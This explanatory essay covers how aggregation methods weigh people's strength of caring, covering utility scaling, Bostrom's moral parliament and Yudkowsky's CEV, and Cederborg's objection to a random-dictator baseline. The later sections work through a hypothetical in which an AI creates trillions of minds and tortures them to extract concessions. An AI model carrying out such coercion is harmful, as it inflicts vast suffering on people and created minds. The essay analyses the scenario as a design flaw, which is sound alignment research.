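# Weighing People by How Much They Care, and How Creating Minds Can Distort the Weights

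## What it means to compare how much people care

A group that must make one decision for all its members can count every opinion equally or give more say to members who have more at stake. Economists and moral philosophers have developed several methods that take stakes into account, and some writers on AI would build such a method into a very powerful system so that it acts on the combined values of many people. Unlike a simple vote, these methods need a common scale for comparing how much different people care. People disagree about whether such a scale exists, and when several are available, the choice among them can decide the outcome.

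AI complicates the matter because a sufficiently capable system might create vast numbers of minds that can suffer or have preferences of their own. The weights would shift if these minds joined the population whose preferences count, or if existing people came to care about them. Nobody has built a system that does this, and the arguments are thought experiments. Many come from a few forum posts by Thomas Cederborg, who asks what an AI would do if its designers succeeded in giving it exactly the goal they chose.

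### What a head count leaves out

Ana and Ben share a flat. Ben would like to practise the drums tonight, but Ana wants quiet because she has an exam in the morning. If they vote, they tie. If they had a third flatmate, Carla, who slightly enjoys hearing the drums, Ana would lose two to one. She would lose by the same margin if she were recovering from surgery, because a vote records which option each person prefers but not how strongly they prefer it.

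Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, gives an extreme example. He imagines an AI that follows the Condorcet criterion, a rule from voting theory that chooses an option if it beats every other in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The AI then does so, no matter how weak the majority's preference is. Cederborg grants that the rule is harmless enough in ordinary elections, where a majority that barely cares won't risk civil war to persecute half the country, but the AI in his example removes that risk.

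Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, gives a gentler case in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an Arbital page about his proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. He thinks animal-rights supporters don't have to seize control of such an AI to make sure that it protects animals. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which each delegate has limited influence and may use a large part of it on a single decision. Yudkowsky supposes that most people would get little out of hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

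Suppose 100 people each have 100 points to spread over 100 decisions, one of which is whether to allow harm to animals. Ninety-five of them spread their points evenly, which puts 95 points on allowing it. The other five are activists who put all their points on forbidding it, for a total of 500. The activists win but have no points left for the other 99 decisions. If there were only ten decisions and each person had ten points, the activists would lose 95 to 50, so whether they win depends on how many other decisions there are.

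The example also comes out well because Yudkowsky assumes that hardly anyone badly wants animals to suffer. The same budget would serve a minority that did. The budget is also itself a scale for comparing people, since it gives everyone 100 points whether they care desperately or faintly about everything.

### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

The standard way of putting numbers on caring comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. A ranking alone doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are, so the numbers are based on the person's choices among gambles. Suppose Ana would most like a garden at the end of her street, then a playground, then a car park. If she is indifferent between the playground for certain and a coin toss between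 the garden and the car park, the playground's utility is exactly halfway between the other two. If she would give up the playground only for at least an 80% chance of the garden, with the car park otherwise, its utility is four-fifths of the way up from the car park's to the garden's. If her choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, a single set of numbers represents all of them, in the sense that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

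The numbers are not unique, though. Preferences fix them only "up to a positive affine transformation", in the words of the textbook *Game Theory* (2013). This means that anyone may multiply all of Ana's numbers by the same positive amount *b* and add the same constant *a*. The average utility of every gamble then changes from *u* to *a* + *bu*, but the order of the gambles stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures with different zeros and different-sized degrees.

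For Ana alone this does little harm. It remains true on every version of her numbers that going from car park to garden is worth twice as much to her as going from car park to playground. "Ana cares twice as much as Ben" is a different sort of claim. The philosopher Christian List sets out what it requires in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). It is a statement about a ratio:

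(Ana's utility with the change − her utility without it) ÷ (Ben's utility with the change − his utility without it) = 2

If we can multiply Ana's numbers by one factor and Ben's by another, the ratio between them can take any positive value. A claim about that ratio is neither true nor false until someone specifies how the two units relate.

The problem appears when we add the numbers up. Here Ana and Ben choose what to put at the end of the street, first with one version of Ana's utility function and then with the same function multiplied by ten.

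| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ana × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 32 |
| Playground | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Car park | 1 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 17 |

The first sum ranks the car park first and the garden last, and the new sum reverses the order. Ana's preferences are the same in both sums. She would accept and refuse the same gambles, and she still values the playground at the midpoint between the other two. The verdict flips once the multiplier passes 2.5, and nothing in either person's preferences shows which side of 2.5 is correct.

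Adding a constant is less harmful. If we add 100 to each of Ana's numbers, every total rises by 100, so the winner stays the same. This is why, as the economist John Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), a method that maximises the sum of utilities needs a common unit but not a common zero. But he assumes a fixed number of people and treats population policy as an exception. If a decision creates a new person, that person's number is added to the total, so whether it is above or below zero determines whether creating them counts as a gain or a loss. List accordingly treats comparisons against a shared zero as a separate kind, which a common unit does not make possible.

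In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if one simply added everybody's utility functions and ignored scaling. A commenter answered that one knows the functions only up to a shift and a rescaling, and Yudkowsky called the scaling factor "the big issue". He considered two ways to set it. One was an auction in which all parties have the same amount of money to spend. For the other, he imagined trading with an AI that wants only paperclips. He would refuse a deal that gave it a whole star's worth of paperclips for every small sentient being he gained, and he wondered whether the scale should depend on how much matter each side's demands take up. The two methods could give different answers to the same dispute.

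### Whether anyone can compare two people

Many economists concluded that nobody can compare how much different people care. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that one person cannot measure by introspection what goes on in another's mind, and Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, wrote that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". William Stanley Jevons had already imagined one mind a thousand times more susceptible than another in every direction, a difference that no observer could detect. Scarantino recounts in *Values in Economic Science* that the "New Welfare Economics" that emerged in 1939 dropped such comparisons from the discipline, as Robbins had recommended.

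Robbins was less opposed to interpersonal comparisons than his reputation suggests. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted 1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with a colleague, Roy Harrod, "very slender". Mises Wire, an Austrian-school economics outlet, would ban the comparisons from welfare economics altogether, but even it concedes that he did not dismiss them as meaningless.

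Arrow proved that if we know only how each person ranks the options, and not how much they care compared with others, no procedure for combining those rankings into a collective ranking can meet even a short list of minimal conditions. List notes that the theorem no longer applies when utilities can be compared between people, and that suitable procedures then exist.

Harsanyi thought that the sceptics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has a fair idea which friend would enjoy it most. If everyone had the same tastes, Ana could work out Ben's utility by imagining herself in his situation. Because tastes differ, she must also imagine having his psychology, as his genes, upbringing and experience have formed it. Harsanyi wrote this as a single function *V*, which takes a person's circumstances and psychological make-up and returns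 a utility. Everything that distinguishes Ana from Ben goes into the make-up, so *V* is the same for both. Nobody knows *V* well, and Harsanyi expected serious mistakes, above all about people from very different backgrounds, but unreliable judgements can still be meaningful. He admitted, for example, that he might never find out whether devotees of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

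This defence has a gap. If a *V* correctly predicts what every kind of person would choose, it will still do so after we multiply its values by ten for only the people with Ana's psychology, but the comparison between Ana and Ben will change. The "psychological laws" that Harsanyi appeals to would have to determine which version is right, and we can't tell which it is from choices alone.

List accepts that conclusion in a general form but denies that it rules out comparisons. Even the strongest evidence he considers fits several incompatible comparisons. He likens this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's account of translation, in which rival dictionaries can fit everything that speakers of a language do, but people still translate because convention has settled on one. A moral judgement that certain conditions matter equally in everyone, or a fixed link between utility and something observable,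 could settle comparisons of utility in a similar way. The comparison then depends partly on a decision, which someone has to defend on grounds other than the evidence.

The philosopher Mathew Coakley thinks the difficulty is entirely one of knowledge. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* (2015), he imagines ten students who each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string. Nobody may measure the pieces, but each student reports which is longer, and seven say the red. One student may have cut an enormous length of blue, but Coakley argues that without evidence of this, the justified belief is that there is more red string overall. His main premise, Unbiasedness, is that we should treat information from every individual alike unless there is a reason not to. He supports it both as sound scientific method, since it avoids inventing hidden differences, and as a moral principle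 of equal concern.

Coakley's reasoning answers Jevons rather well, because we have no reason to suppose that one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another if nothing shows it. It helps minorities less, since when we know only which of two options each person prefers, it favors the majority's choice, as a head count would. Rankings of more options help somewhat, because someone who ranks many other things between two options probably sees a bigger gap between them.

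Both defences are weaker when applied to created minds. Ana can guess at Ben's feelings because they are built alike and have lived somewhat similar lives, but an artificial mind could differ from her more than any human stranger does. Unbiasedness holds only while there is no evidence of a difference, and if an engineer designed a mind to care a thousand times as much as a person does, the design would be such evidence.

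### From one person's theories to billions of people

The same problem arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant meal, or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not what she ought to do, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Their default advice for such moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means scoring each option by the strength of the reasons for it under each moral theory, multiplying each score by one's confidence in that theory, and adding up the results.

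Suppose Alice is 80% confident in a theory on which the meal is better by one unit, and 20% confident in a theory on which the nets are better by some larger amount, *L*. The meal has the higher expected value if 0.8 > 0.2 × *L*, which means *L* must be below 4. But each theory's unit is as arbitrary as Ana's or Ben's, and neither theory provides a way to convert between them. This is formally the same problem as comparing people, with degrees of confidence in place of numbers of people. The book's chapter on rescaling theories so that they can be added draws on a paper that treats people and theories together.

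Comparing moral theories and comparing people involve the same mathematics, so a solution proposed for one can be tried on the other. Bostrom proposed his parliament in 2009 for one person's moral theories. Yudkowsky applied it to all of humanity, as part of coherent extrapolated volition, on an Arbital page that *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) dates to 2016.

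Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its makers could reliably give it any goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should follow what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. For example, it would stop a rogue machine from killing people, since nearly everyone might want that, but it would not choose pizza toppings, because people's preferences differ. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less consensus to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. He regards the scheme as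 far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and nobody has implemented it.

Cederborg objects to weighing people the way one weighs moral theories. Utilitarianism and an ethics of rights disagree, but it would be very surprising if one of them required an AI to harm the other or what it values. Among billions of people, he argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, some certainly do want others to suffer. He concedes that a moral theory could in principle call for harm to a rival, and that Bostrom's parliament would then go wrong in the same way. But he claims that an AI weighing people would be reckless to ignore hostility, even though one person weighing theories can reasonably ignore it. That seems right about people as they are, given the long history of persecuting heretics, which Cederborg has in mind.

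However, CEV would consult people as they would be after learning and reflecting, which might remove some hostility. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. A Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg gives a harder case from animal rights. He contrasts Todd, who opposes all suffering, with Jeff, who cares most about moral purity. Jeff assumes that people eat meat because they are badly informed. If he found that many would keep eating it even with full knowledge and time to reflect, he would want them punished as a matter of principle. Until then, no conversation could distinguish him from Todd. The learning and reflection that are supposed to rid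 Fred of his hatred would thus bring out Jeff's wish to punish, and a method that gives more say to strong feeling would favor that wish as readily as Todd's wish to protect. Neither writer can say how many people resemble Jeff, which is an empirical question.

### Participants and objects of concern

In Yudkowsky's example, the activists are participants, meaning that the method counts their preferences, while the animals are objects of concern. CEV consults only existing humans, so what happens to a pig affects the result because some human cares about it. A being can be both a participant and an object of concern, like a child whose parents care about them from birth and who can also vote at eighteen.

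A created mind could play either part. As a participant, it adds its own preferences to the count. In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, the commenter gwern warned that simply adding utilities would create a large incentive to become a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a being whose satisfaction outweighs everyone else's, and compared this to stuffing ballot boxes. Another commenter imagined gathering a group of people, brainwashing them into chosen values and turning them into such monsters. A reply suggested a possible defence: consulting only the people who existed before the AI did.

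That defence does not cover what the participants care about. Cederborg imagines an AI that designs minds so that one person will care about them as much as possible. The list of participants stays the same, but that person now has far more to lose, and any method that tracks how strongly people care must reflect the difference. Ignoring every stake that participants have in the fate of others would prevent this, but it would also mean ignoring the activist's concern for animals.

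## A parliament in which any delegate might win

Bostrom's 2009 post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* describes a parliament in which each moral theory that a person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person acts on the result. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total well-being in the world. The utilitarian delegates could give way on most questions in return for support on the few they care about most. The person would then live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

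Bostrom offered this as a kind of metaphor and didn't think it exactly correct. He never specified who sets the parliament's agenda, for example. He added in a follow-up comment that delegates should not blackmail one another, though he had no full account of what that rules out. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong thread, reproduces the comment.

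### What the delegates can trade

The first formal treatment, Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), came twelve years after Bostrom's post. It illustrates the idea with Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would order the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think a parliament of 100 delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, because sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten the clams, but none strongly oppose the curry.

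That verdict assumes that the 40 human-welfare delegates care only mildly about dinner. They rank the curry last of the three dishes, so they would have no reason to vote for it if dinner were the only question before the parliament. They might agree to it if other delegates supported them on another vote in return. We can therefore tell how strongly a theory's delegates care about one question only from what they would give up on others.

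A commenter in the 2014 thread described a case in which delegates have nothing to trade. Someone on their deathbed has one decision left, between options A and B. A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to another. If the second theory is slightly more probable, the parliament chooses A. Another participant proposed adding dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that delegates would always have something to bargain with.

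The parliament appeals to Newberry and Ord partly because it limits how much influence a theory can gain from high stakes. They imagine a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness, this theory could dominate someone's life even if they thought it almost certainly false, because its stakes are so high. In a parliament, it would get only a delegate or two, however high its stakes.

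### Voting as if by lottery

In an ordinary majority vote, 51 delegates who agree need nothing from the other 49. Bostrom wanted to remove the majority threshold, so he had the delegates act as if the parliament would choose by chance, with each option's probability equal to its share of the votes. An option with 49% of the votes would then have a 49% chance of winning, which gives the majority a reason to bargain. The delegates aren't told that the parliament actually adopts whichever option receives the most votes, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

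Newberry and Ord begin with a real lottery, which they call proportional chances voting. The delegates may trade votes, propose new options or agree on a compromise before each casts one vote. Suppose two equally large groups each rate their own favourite at 10 and the other group's at 1. If they fail to agree, each group has an even chance of winning, so its expected rating is 5.5. Both groups would therefore accept a compromise they rate at 6 but refuse one they rate at 5.

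However, a real lottery could select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore adopt Bostrom's device, in which the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that they don't.

The pretence hurts a minority that can't strike a deal. If delegates split 60–40 and no compromise is acceptable, the minority would win 40% of the time in a real lottery but never wins in a pretended one. The pretence can also hurt a majority. Suppose 70 delegates divide their votes equally among ten options that they like almost equally, while the other 30 vote for something the 70 detest. Because the 70 believe the vote is a lottery, they see no point in uniting behind one option, which wouldn't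 reduce the detested option's 30% chance. But the option with the most votes wins, so the detested one is chosen with 30 votes to seven for each of the others.

Newberry and Ord avoid the name "Random Dictator", which voting theorists use for a procedure that picks one voter at random and gives that voter whatever they want. In their parliament the winning vote may be for a compromise, which would make the name misleading. The objection is fair, but the name does fit what happens if bargaining fails. Each delegate then votes for its favourite outcome, and each favourite has a chance of being imposed on everyone. A participant in the 2014 thread described this lottery as a natural "disagreement point", the result each side expects without a deal. Every offer in the parliament has to improve on this random-dictator baseline.

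### One delegate for every living human

When Yudkowsky first proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), he gave no formula for weighing strong wishes against weak ones. On the Arbital page, he uses Bostrom's parliament to weigh them, with every living human represented equally. Cederborg calls the result PCEV, for parliamentary CEV.

Yudkowsky includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because ignoring powerless people would be unfair and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. He leaves out the dead, whom the living can honour if they wish. He thinks it reasonable that people who want to protect animals should have to use some of their own bargaining strength to do so. He considers "the people who are still alive" a simple line that everyone involved could agree on.

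In this version, Cederborg has the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes can go in circles. Newberry and Ord give the standard example of three equally weighted theories. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Combining everything into one decision removes the problem but makes the decision far too complicated for a human to work out, though this might be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence.

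Moving from theories to people also removes a safeguard. Someone who finds a cruel moral theory absurd can give it a probability of zero, so that it gets no delegates, but a cruel person gets the same representation as everyone else.

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky worries about a cruel majority, a far larger group than the one in Cederborg's objection. He imagines that 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, favour a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them, and that they would gain so much from it that a parliament could not protect the minority who object.

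### Five people and a cake

The bargaining in Newberry and Ord's parliament produces a comparison of how much is at stake for different theories, although they say that the parliament makes no such comparison. They are right in one sense, since each delegate only has to compare outcomes by its own standards.

A LessWrong reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested that the trouble would appear with just five people and two goods, cake and spanking, if one of the five were a sadist. The reviewer gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Suppose there are five slices of cake. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan would each like one, and each values a slice at 1, no cake at 0, and a spanking without cake at −10. Sid would most like to eat the whole cake and spank the other four. If they reach no agreement, their delegates expect a four-in-five chance that everyone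 gets a slice and a one-in-five chance that Sid gets his way. To Ana this gamble is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

She would therefore rather let Sid have the whole cake, which leaves her with 0. She would even accept a light smack, which she rates at −1. The other three would do the same.

Now suppose that Sid is merely greedy. He wants all the cake but has no interest in spanking anyone. The gamble is then worth 0.8 to Ana, so she would give up at most a fifth of her slice to avoid it. Greedy Sid has as many delegates as sadistic Sid, who can demand all five slices, but he can hope for less than two.

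The general rule takes only a little algebra. Let *H* be the outcome that most people want, *M* the worst outcome that a hostile group would impose, and *L* a compromise. Let *e* be the hostile group's share of the delegates, and suppose that everyone else would vote for *H* if bargaining failed. For someone outside the group, the baseline is worth

(1 − *e*) × *u*(*H*) + *e* × *u*(*M*)

That person accepts *L* when *u*(*L*) is at least this much, which is the same as saying that

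*u*(*H*) − *u*(*L*) ≤ *e* × [*u*(*H*) − *u*(*M*)]

The left side is what the person loses by accepting the compromise. The right side is the distance from their favourite outcome to the worst threat, multiplied by the chance that the threat comes true. In practice the others wouldn't all have the same favourite, so the average value to the person of the others' favourites would replace *u*(*H*), but the threat would work the same way.

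If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold and her answer stays the same. The parliament therefore needs no common unit for Ana and Ben. It measures each person's loss as a fraction of the distance to what they dread. Suppose that *L* would be an equal loss for Ana and Ben on some common scale, but Ana dreads *M* twice as much as Ben does. As a fraction of the distance to *M*, her loss is half of his, so the parliament treats her as minding *L* half as much. Cederborg calls this an "interpersonal strength of caring" metric implicit in the negotiation rules. He points out that if *M* is bad enough, the metric classes people as practically indifferent between *L* and the outcome they want, however terrible *L* is.

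Another rule, which a commenter considers in the 2014 thread, has the same effect as the lottery. It gives each side the same fraction of the distance between its own worst and best outcomes. Suppose Ana wants a beach holiday and Ben wants to visit a city. On a scale from 0% for the city, her worst outcome, to 100% for the beach, Ana puts the countryside at 90%. Ben, whose worst outcome is the beach, puts it at 40%. A draw with a two-thirds chance of the countryside and a one-third chance of the city then gets each of them 60% of the way from worst to best. If Ana comes to fear cities so much that she puts the countryside at 99%, keeping the fractions equal requires raising the city's chance to about 37%, so her greater fear makes her more likely to end up there.

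### How a worse wish buys more

Yudkowsky gave a larger example in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves. He also supposes that Heaven is worth 1 to each of the others, nothing is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. The baseline is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. Getting nothing is slightly better, so they would hand over the whole future to escape a 1% chance of Hell.

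The 100 is an assumption for the sake of argument. Yudkowsky says that people's utility functions have "negative skew" if an enemy could harm them far more than a friend could help them with the same resources. Many people would say this of themselves, since they wouldn't accept a minute of the worst pain for a minute of the best pleasure. The break-even point in his example is 99, and it rises as the group shrinks. One person among eight billion could demand the whole future only if Hell were about eight billion times as bad as Heaven is good. Cederborg thinks a clever AI could always conceive of something bad enough. The AI may be able to imagine it, but people's dread would also have to keep growing as the horrors got worse. If there were a limit to how bad anything could be for someone, a small enough group could extract very little from them.

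Within such a limit, the same 1% of delegates can obtain very different concessions, depending on what they want most:

| What the 1% want for everyone else | Its value to the others | Worst deal the others would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A future almost as good as Heaven | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.99 |
| Hell | −100 | −0.01 |
| A Hell ten times worse | −1,000 | −9.01 |

A group with a mild wish can expect a trivial concession, while a group that wants others to have nothing can expect up to a hundredth of the others' future. In the last row, the others would accept an outcome far worse than nothing. Newberry and Ord's limit on fanatical theories doesn't prevent this, because a fixed number of delegates restricts what a group can gain from its own intensity, but the gain here depends on how intensely everyone else fears the group. One of their arguments for the lottery is that even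 a strong majority will make real concessions so that nobody casts a vote the majority would hate to see drawn, and a hostile minority relies on the same incentive.

Cederborg's fanatics believe that heretics deserve to suffer and would want it even if there were nobody to bargain with, so their delegates aren't bluffing. Because the delegates expect a lottery, voting for *M* is the best way to represent the fanatics. A ban on blackmail of the kind Bostrom had in mind could stop a delegate from threatening something its own side doesn't want, but it wouldn't affect a delegate who sincerely reports what its side wants most.

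### How much the others would actually pay

The hostile group must also agree to any deal. It accepts *L* only if, by its own measure, *L* is at least a fraction *e* of the way from *H* to *M*, whereas the others accept *L* only if it is at most that fraction by theirs. If the group's preferences are the exact reverse of everyone else's, the two measures coincide, so the only deals left are those that both sides regard as exactly as good as the lottery, and nobody gains by bargaining. On Yudkowsky's numbers, "nothing" is 1/101 of the way from Heaven to Hell, so a perfect opposite would narrowly refuse it.

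The hostile group can gain from a deal if the two sides value the compromise differently. In Yudkowsky's example, the group can use the resources it receives for its own purposes, so it has reasons to take the future besides depriving others of it. Cederborg assumes instead that his fanatics would trade a small chance of inflicting the maximum punishment for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. Either assumption could hold for real people, though it would be harder to reach a deal with someone who hates others in exact proportion to how much they love themselves.

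Even when both sides would gain, the inequality only limits how much the others would give up. Yudkowsky's conclusion that a hostile 1% can take everything assumes, in effect, that the 1% can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to choices among moral theories. Bargaining theory offers less one-sided rules, such as the Nash bargaining solution, which participants in the 2014 thread discussed. It chooses the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the baseline.

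Suppose there are 100 people, one of them hostile, and they can divide the future in any proportion. If the hostile person gets a share *c*, each of the others has 1 − *c*, which is 1.01 − *c* above their baseline of −0.01. Suppose the hostile person rates Heaven for the others at 0, Hell for them at 1 and taking the whole future for himself at 0.5. His baseline is 0.01, so his gain is 0.5*c* − 0.01. The Nash solution maximises

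(1.01 − *c*)⁹⁹ × (0.5*c* − 0.01)

The product is largest when *c* is about 0.03, so the hostile person gets 3% of the future, which is more than his share of the population. If Hell were 10,000 times as bad as Heaven is good and nothing else changed, the same rule would give him the whole future. A gentler bargaining rule reduces what a hostile minority can take, but the minority still gets more the worse its wishes are.

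In the version where the lottery is only a pretence, the majority makes concessions to avoid something that could not happen. If the 99% had refused every offer and voted for Heaven, they would have won by 99 votes to one. They give in because the rules prevent them from knowing this. Telling them would remove the hostile group's leverage, but Cederborg warns that the result would be a different kind of AI, with its own serious problems. Without the expectation of a lottery, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

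### What Yudkowsky conceded

In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with the observation and accepts it without reservation, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition, and that this may include himself. He thinks people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't have tried to implement it anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

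Yudkowsky's concession covers only the baseline. He doesn't withdraw the parliament, which could in principle start from some other baseline, or the idea that people who care more should have more say. His passage about animal-rights activists still appears just above the note. He also doesn't address Cederborg's broader claim that any AI built to do what a group wants leaves each member exposed to what the others want done to them.

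On his profile page at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Cederborg writes that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, and that a successfully implemented parliamentary CEV would have been "massively worse than extinction". The decade is right if one counts from Bostrom's post, but Yudkowsky had applied the parliament to people only about seven years before he added his note. Cederborg's prediction depends on several things nobody knows: whether some people would remain hostile after learning and reflecting, whether they would prefer a deal to the lottery, and whether everyone else's dread would be great enough to make up for the group's small size. The Arbital page also describes a safeguard against a cruel majority, under which the project's contributors, extrapolated in the same way as everyone else, could veto the result. That veto might stop a cruel minority too,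 although Yudkowsky doesn't mention it in his note.

He doesn't mention created minds either, though in Cederborg's original example they are what makes the lesser punishment so terrible.

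## Creating minds for someone to care about

The example in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* begins with a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics. They want the AI to hurt the heretics as much as it can, which Cederborg calls the maximum punishment. They sincerely want this, but would settle for a lesser punishment that was much more likely. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser one. Because every delegate expects a lottery, the heretics' delegates agree.

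In the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ (a million billion) minds for each heretic, designed so that this heretic will care about their well-being as much as possible. It then subjects every mind to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10¹⁵ subjective years. Cederborg adds that the created minds must be heretics too, presumably because the fanatics don't want to hurt anyone else. With eight billion people on Earth, the AI would create about 8 × 10²⁴ minds, and each would suffer for more than 70,000 times the age of the universe.

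Creating minds for the heretics to care about doesn't change what they value. Suppose Ana has a daughter. Ana would be horrified if someone built a mind with her daughter's memories and sense of humour in order to torture it, even if the idea had never occurred to her. The AI only has to work out which possible minds would horrify her most. These minds have no delegates of their own (created minds that vote are a separate problem), so they affect the negotiation only because Ana cares about them.

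### How a horror counts as a small loss

Ana's delegate accepts a compromise if it costs her at most *e* times what the threat would cost her, where *e* is the fanatics' share of the delegates. Cederborg doesn't put a number on the maximum punishment, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that one person in a billion is a fanatic, which comes to eight people worldwide. Suppose also that Ana's concern is proportional to the number of minds that suffer, and count each tormented mind as a loss of 1. The lesser punishment then costs her 10¹⁵, and her delegate accepts it if

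10¹⁵ ≤ 10⁻⁹ × (her loss under the maximum punishment)

A maximum punishment that makes her worse off by 10²⁴ is therefore enough. The AI could reach that figure by treating a billion times as many minds the same way.

The lesser punishment is now a billionth of the way from the future Ana wanted to the one she dreads, so the parliament treats her like someone who has to lose one pound and whose worst fear is losing a billion. By that measure she is "essentially indifferent", as Cederborg puts it, between the lesser punishment and the outcome she prefers. The fraction would be the same if both punishments involved a thousand times as many minds.

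Ana's delegate isn't reasoning badly, since a one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁴ tormented minds averages out to 10¹⁵, the same number it accepts for certain in the compromise. But the lottery is only a pretence, so the AI never carries out the threat, while it does carry out the compromise because nearly everyone has voted for it.

The fanatics also have to prefer the deal to the lottery. Suppose the maximum punishment involved 10²⁷ minds for each heretic. If the fanatics cared about numbers in proportion, as Ana does, they would value a one-in-a-billion chance of that punishment as much as the certain torment of 10¹⁸ minds, so they would refuse a deal that offered only 10¹⁵. They would hold out for a thousand times as many, and Ana's delegate would still accept. Cederborg's fanatics settle for less because additional victims add little to their satisfaction once the punishment is severe enough.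 The deal in the example therefore depends on additional victims mattering less to the fanatics than they do to Ana.

### How many minds, and which ones

The AI can increase what Ana stands to lose by creating more minds or by creating minds that matter more to her. Suppose she gives a stranger's torment a weight of 1 and her daughter's a weight of 1,000. Then one mind made in her daughter's likeness counts as much as a thousand strangers, and a million such minds count as much as a billion. There is a limit to how much any single mind could mean to her, but the AI can keep creating more minds until it runs out of matter and energy.

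Some people are moved by how many minds an AI creates, and others by how those minds are designed. An impartial person, who cares equally about every mind, would be moved by large numbers of them, whatever their design. Ben might feel nothing for any number of strangers and still care intensely about minds modelled on his brother. Someone who cares only about himself is immune to both, although the AI could still threaten him directly. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg says his argument needs to assume very little about what a person values, because an AI that wanted to hurt someone would be good at finding whatever that person cares about.

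How the minds are designed has little effect on the bargaining. If the minds in both punishments resemble Ana's daughter, both of her losses grow a thousandfold, which makes the deal far worse for her, but her delegate is just as willing to accept it. Her delegate's answer changes only if the minds in one punishment matter more to her than those in the other, or if she also has something else at stake, such as her own safety.

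The number of minds matters most when there are very few fanatics. Suppose the AI could create nobody, and the worst it could do to Ana was torture her for a century. If she minds every second equally, eight fanatics in eight billion people could get her delegate to accept about three seconds of torture, which is a billionth of a century. Fanatics who made up 1% of humanity could get it to accept a year. Both figures would be higher if the AI could keep Ana alive indefinitely, but it could still torture only one Ana. If the AI could create minds, the same eight fanatics could obtain 10¹⁵ victims for every person on Earth.

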